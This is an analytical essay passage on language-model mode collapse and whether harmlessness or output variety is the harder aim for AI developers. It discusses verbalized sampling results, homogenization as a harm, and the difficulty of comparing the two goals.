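| Prompting method | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One reply at a time | 10% | 100% |
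| List of replies | 64% | 96% |
| Verbalized sampling | 67% | 96% |

This is the trade-off between validity and breadth that the theorems describe, and here it was mild. The models found nearly seven times as many of the right answers, and about four in 100 of their replies were wrong. Verbalized sampling did not reduce accuracy on 300 factual questions with one right answer each. The model's top answer was right 32.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% for ordinary prompting.

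### Sameness as a harm

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that a narrow model cannot be harmless, because the loss of variety is itself a harm and should be a central concern of AI safety. Training data already underrepresents some groups, and a model that keeps only the dominant patterns in the data can leave those groups out altogether. According to Rios-Sialer, everyone else loses too, because much new art and knowledge comes from unusual people and ideas.

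In the paper's experiment, the researcher asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, for a love story about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. When the researcher started the story with a male nurse, same-sex relationships became more common. Even when the opening mentioned a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes twisted the story to make the nurse a woman.

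Most nurses are women, so a model that usually writes about female nurses may be reflecting reality. The harm that Rios-Sialer describes comes from exaggeration. If 10% of the nurses in the training stories are men, raising the shares of men and women to the fourth power and rescaling them, as in the earlier example of typicality bias, would leave about one male nurse in 6,600 stories. No single story would be false or offensive, so a test that grades replies one at a time, as most harmlessness tests do, would give this model a perfect score.

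The experiment shows a strong default in one older model on one prompt, but it doesn't measure what readers lose. The case for harm is most convincing when a skewed set of replies misrepresents people, because the skew can be measured and the people affected can say whether it matters to them. Rios-Sialer's framework is designed for this and lets them specify which differences count before anyone measures variety.

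Rios-Sialer also lists "existential risks". If people keep meeting the same few stories, they might find it harder to imagine other ways to live, and might gradually lose influence over their own culture. Rios-Sialer supports this partly by comparing language models to social networks, whose recommendation algorithms the paper links to polarization and, in some cases, violence. These risks are much more speculative. Doshi and Hauser found that AI-assisted stories resembled each other, which is a much smaller effect than a population becoming unable to think of alternatives. The risk would also depend on how much of what people read comes from a few similar models.

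If we accept even the modest version, sameness is a harm, and a model that tells everyone the same few inoffensive stories fails at harmlessness as well as usefulness. Its failure therefore can't show that one is harder than the other. The reconstructed argument works only if "harm" has a narrower meaning, such as dangerous instructions and abuse. That meaning is reasonable, but it reduces the conclusion to the much smaller claim that avoiding dangerous and abusive text is easy, which is false when someone deliberately attacks the model.

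### Comparing two difficulties

Calling one aim harder than another requires a measure of difficulty that applies to both. The effect of the claude.ai system prompt on Fable 5.1's harmful replies looks comparable to the effect of verbalized sampling on Tülu 3's poems, because each came from changing only a prompt.

| Way of comparing | Harmlessness | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 4.9 | 43 |
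| Share of the shortfall removed | 91% | 56% |

Variety improved by more percentage points, but harmlessness came closer to its ideal. Neither comparison is more correct, and neither measures how much the remaining shortfall matters. Losing a third of the variety in some poems is a nuisance, whereas a harmful reply to one request in 200 could be serious.

The number of training examples doesn't show which aim is harder either. Skobelev and colleagues needed about 3,000 survey answers to bring a model close to human variety, and Bianchi and colleagues tested a remedy of a few hundred safety demonstrations, 3% of the training examples. There is no reason to expect the first number to hold for novels or the second for determined attackers.

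The reconstructed argument also holds the two aims to different standards. It counts a model as harmless if the model avoids harm in ordinary conversations, but as useful only if it offers the full range of good replies. Developers have largely met a low standard for both aims, since current models usually give an acceptable answer to an ordinary question and seldom say anything vile. They have not met a high standard for either, because no model covers everything a group of good writers would produce or withstands every attack.

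A familiar argument in AI safety holds that harmlessness is the harder aim. A useful system has to work in the situations its makers had in mind, but a secure one must also work in those that a clever attacker, or a powerful system searching for loopholes, will find. Harmlessness then requires coverage too, because the system must avoid certain replies for every possible wording of every harmful request. This argument has the same weakness as the argument that usefulness is harder, because it compares the two aims under unequal conditions, in this case ordinary ones for usefulness and the worst ones for harmlessness.

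*Position* (2025), a paper on the principle that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless, proposes a "priority order" for cases where these aims conflict, and argues that the balance should depend on the context. A hospital might put harmlessness first, while a publisher might accept more risk for better stories. Developers can use such an order to decide which aim to favor, but the favored aim can still be easier to achieve than the others.

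Even variety alone may not be measurable on a single scale. Kleinberg and Wei proved that when strings differ in several ways at once, there may be no best generator. A generator that covers as much as possible of one candidate set may have to do worse on another, so its designer must decide which sets matter most. A smaller version of this problem arises with stories. Speculative naming made character names much more varied but did not make plots more varied, and how much progress that is depends on whether the reader cares more about names or plots.

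Usefulness would be the harder aim on any reasonable scale if developers had met a high standard of harmlessness with little effort and had failed, despite great effort, to meet even a low standard of usefulness. The record since 2022 doesn't look like that. A developer with one more month still has to choose which aim to work on, but that choice depends on how many repeated stories are as bad as one harmful reply, and measuring mode collapse can't determine that number.
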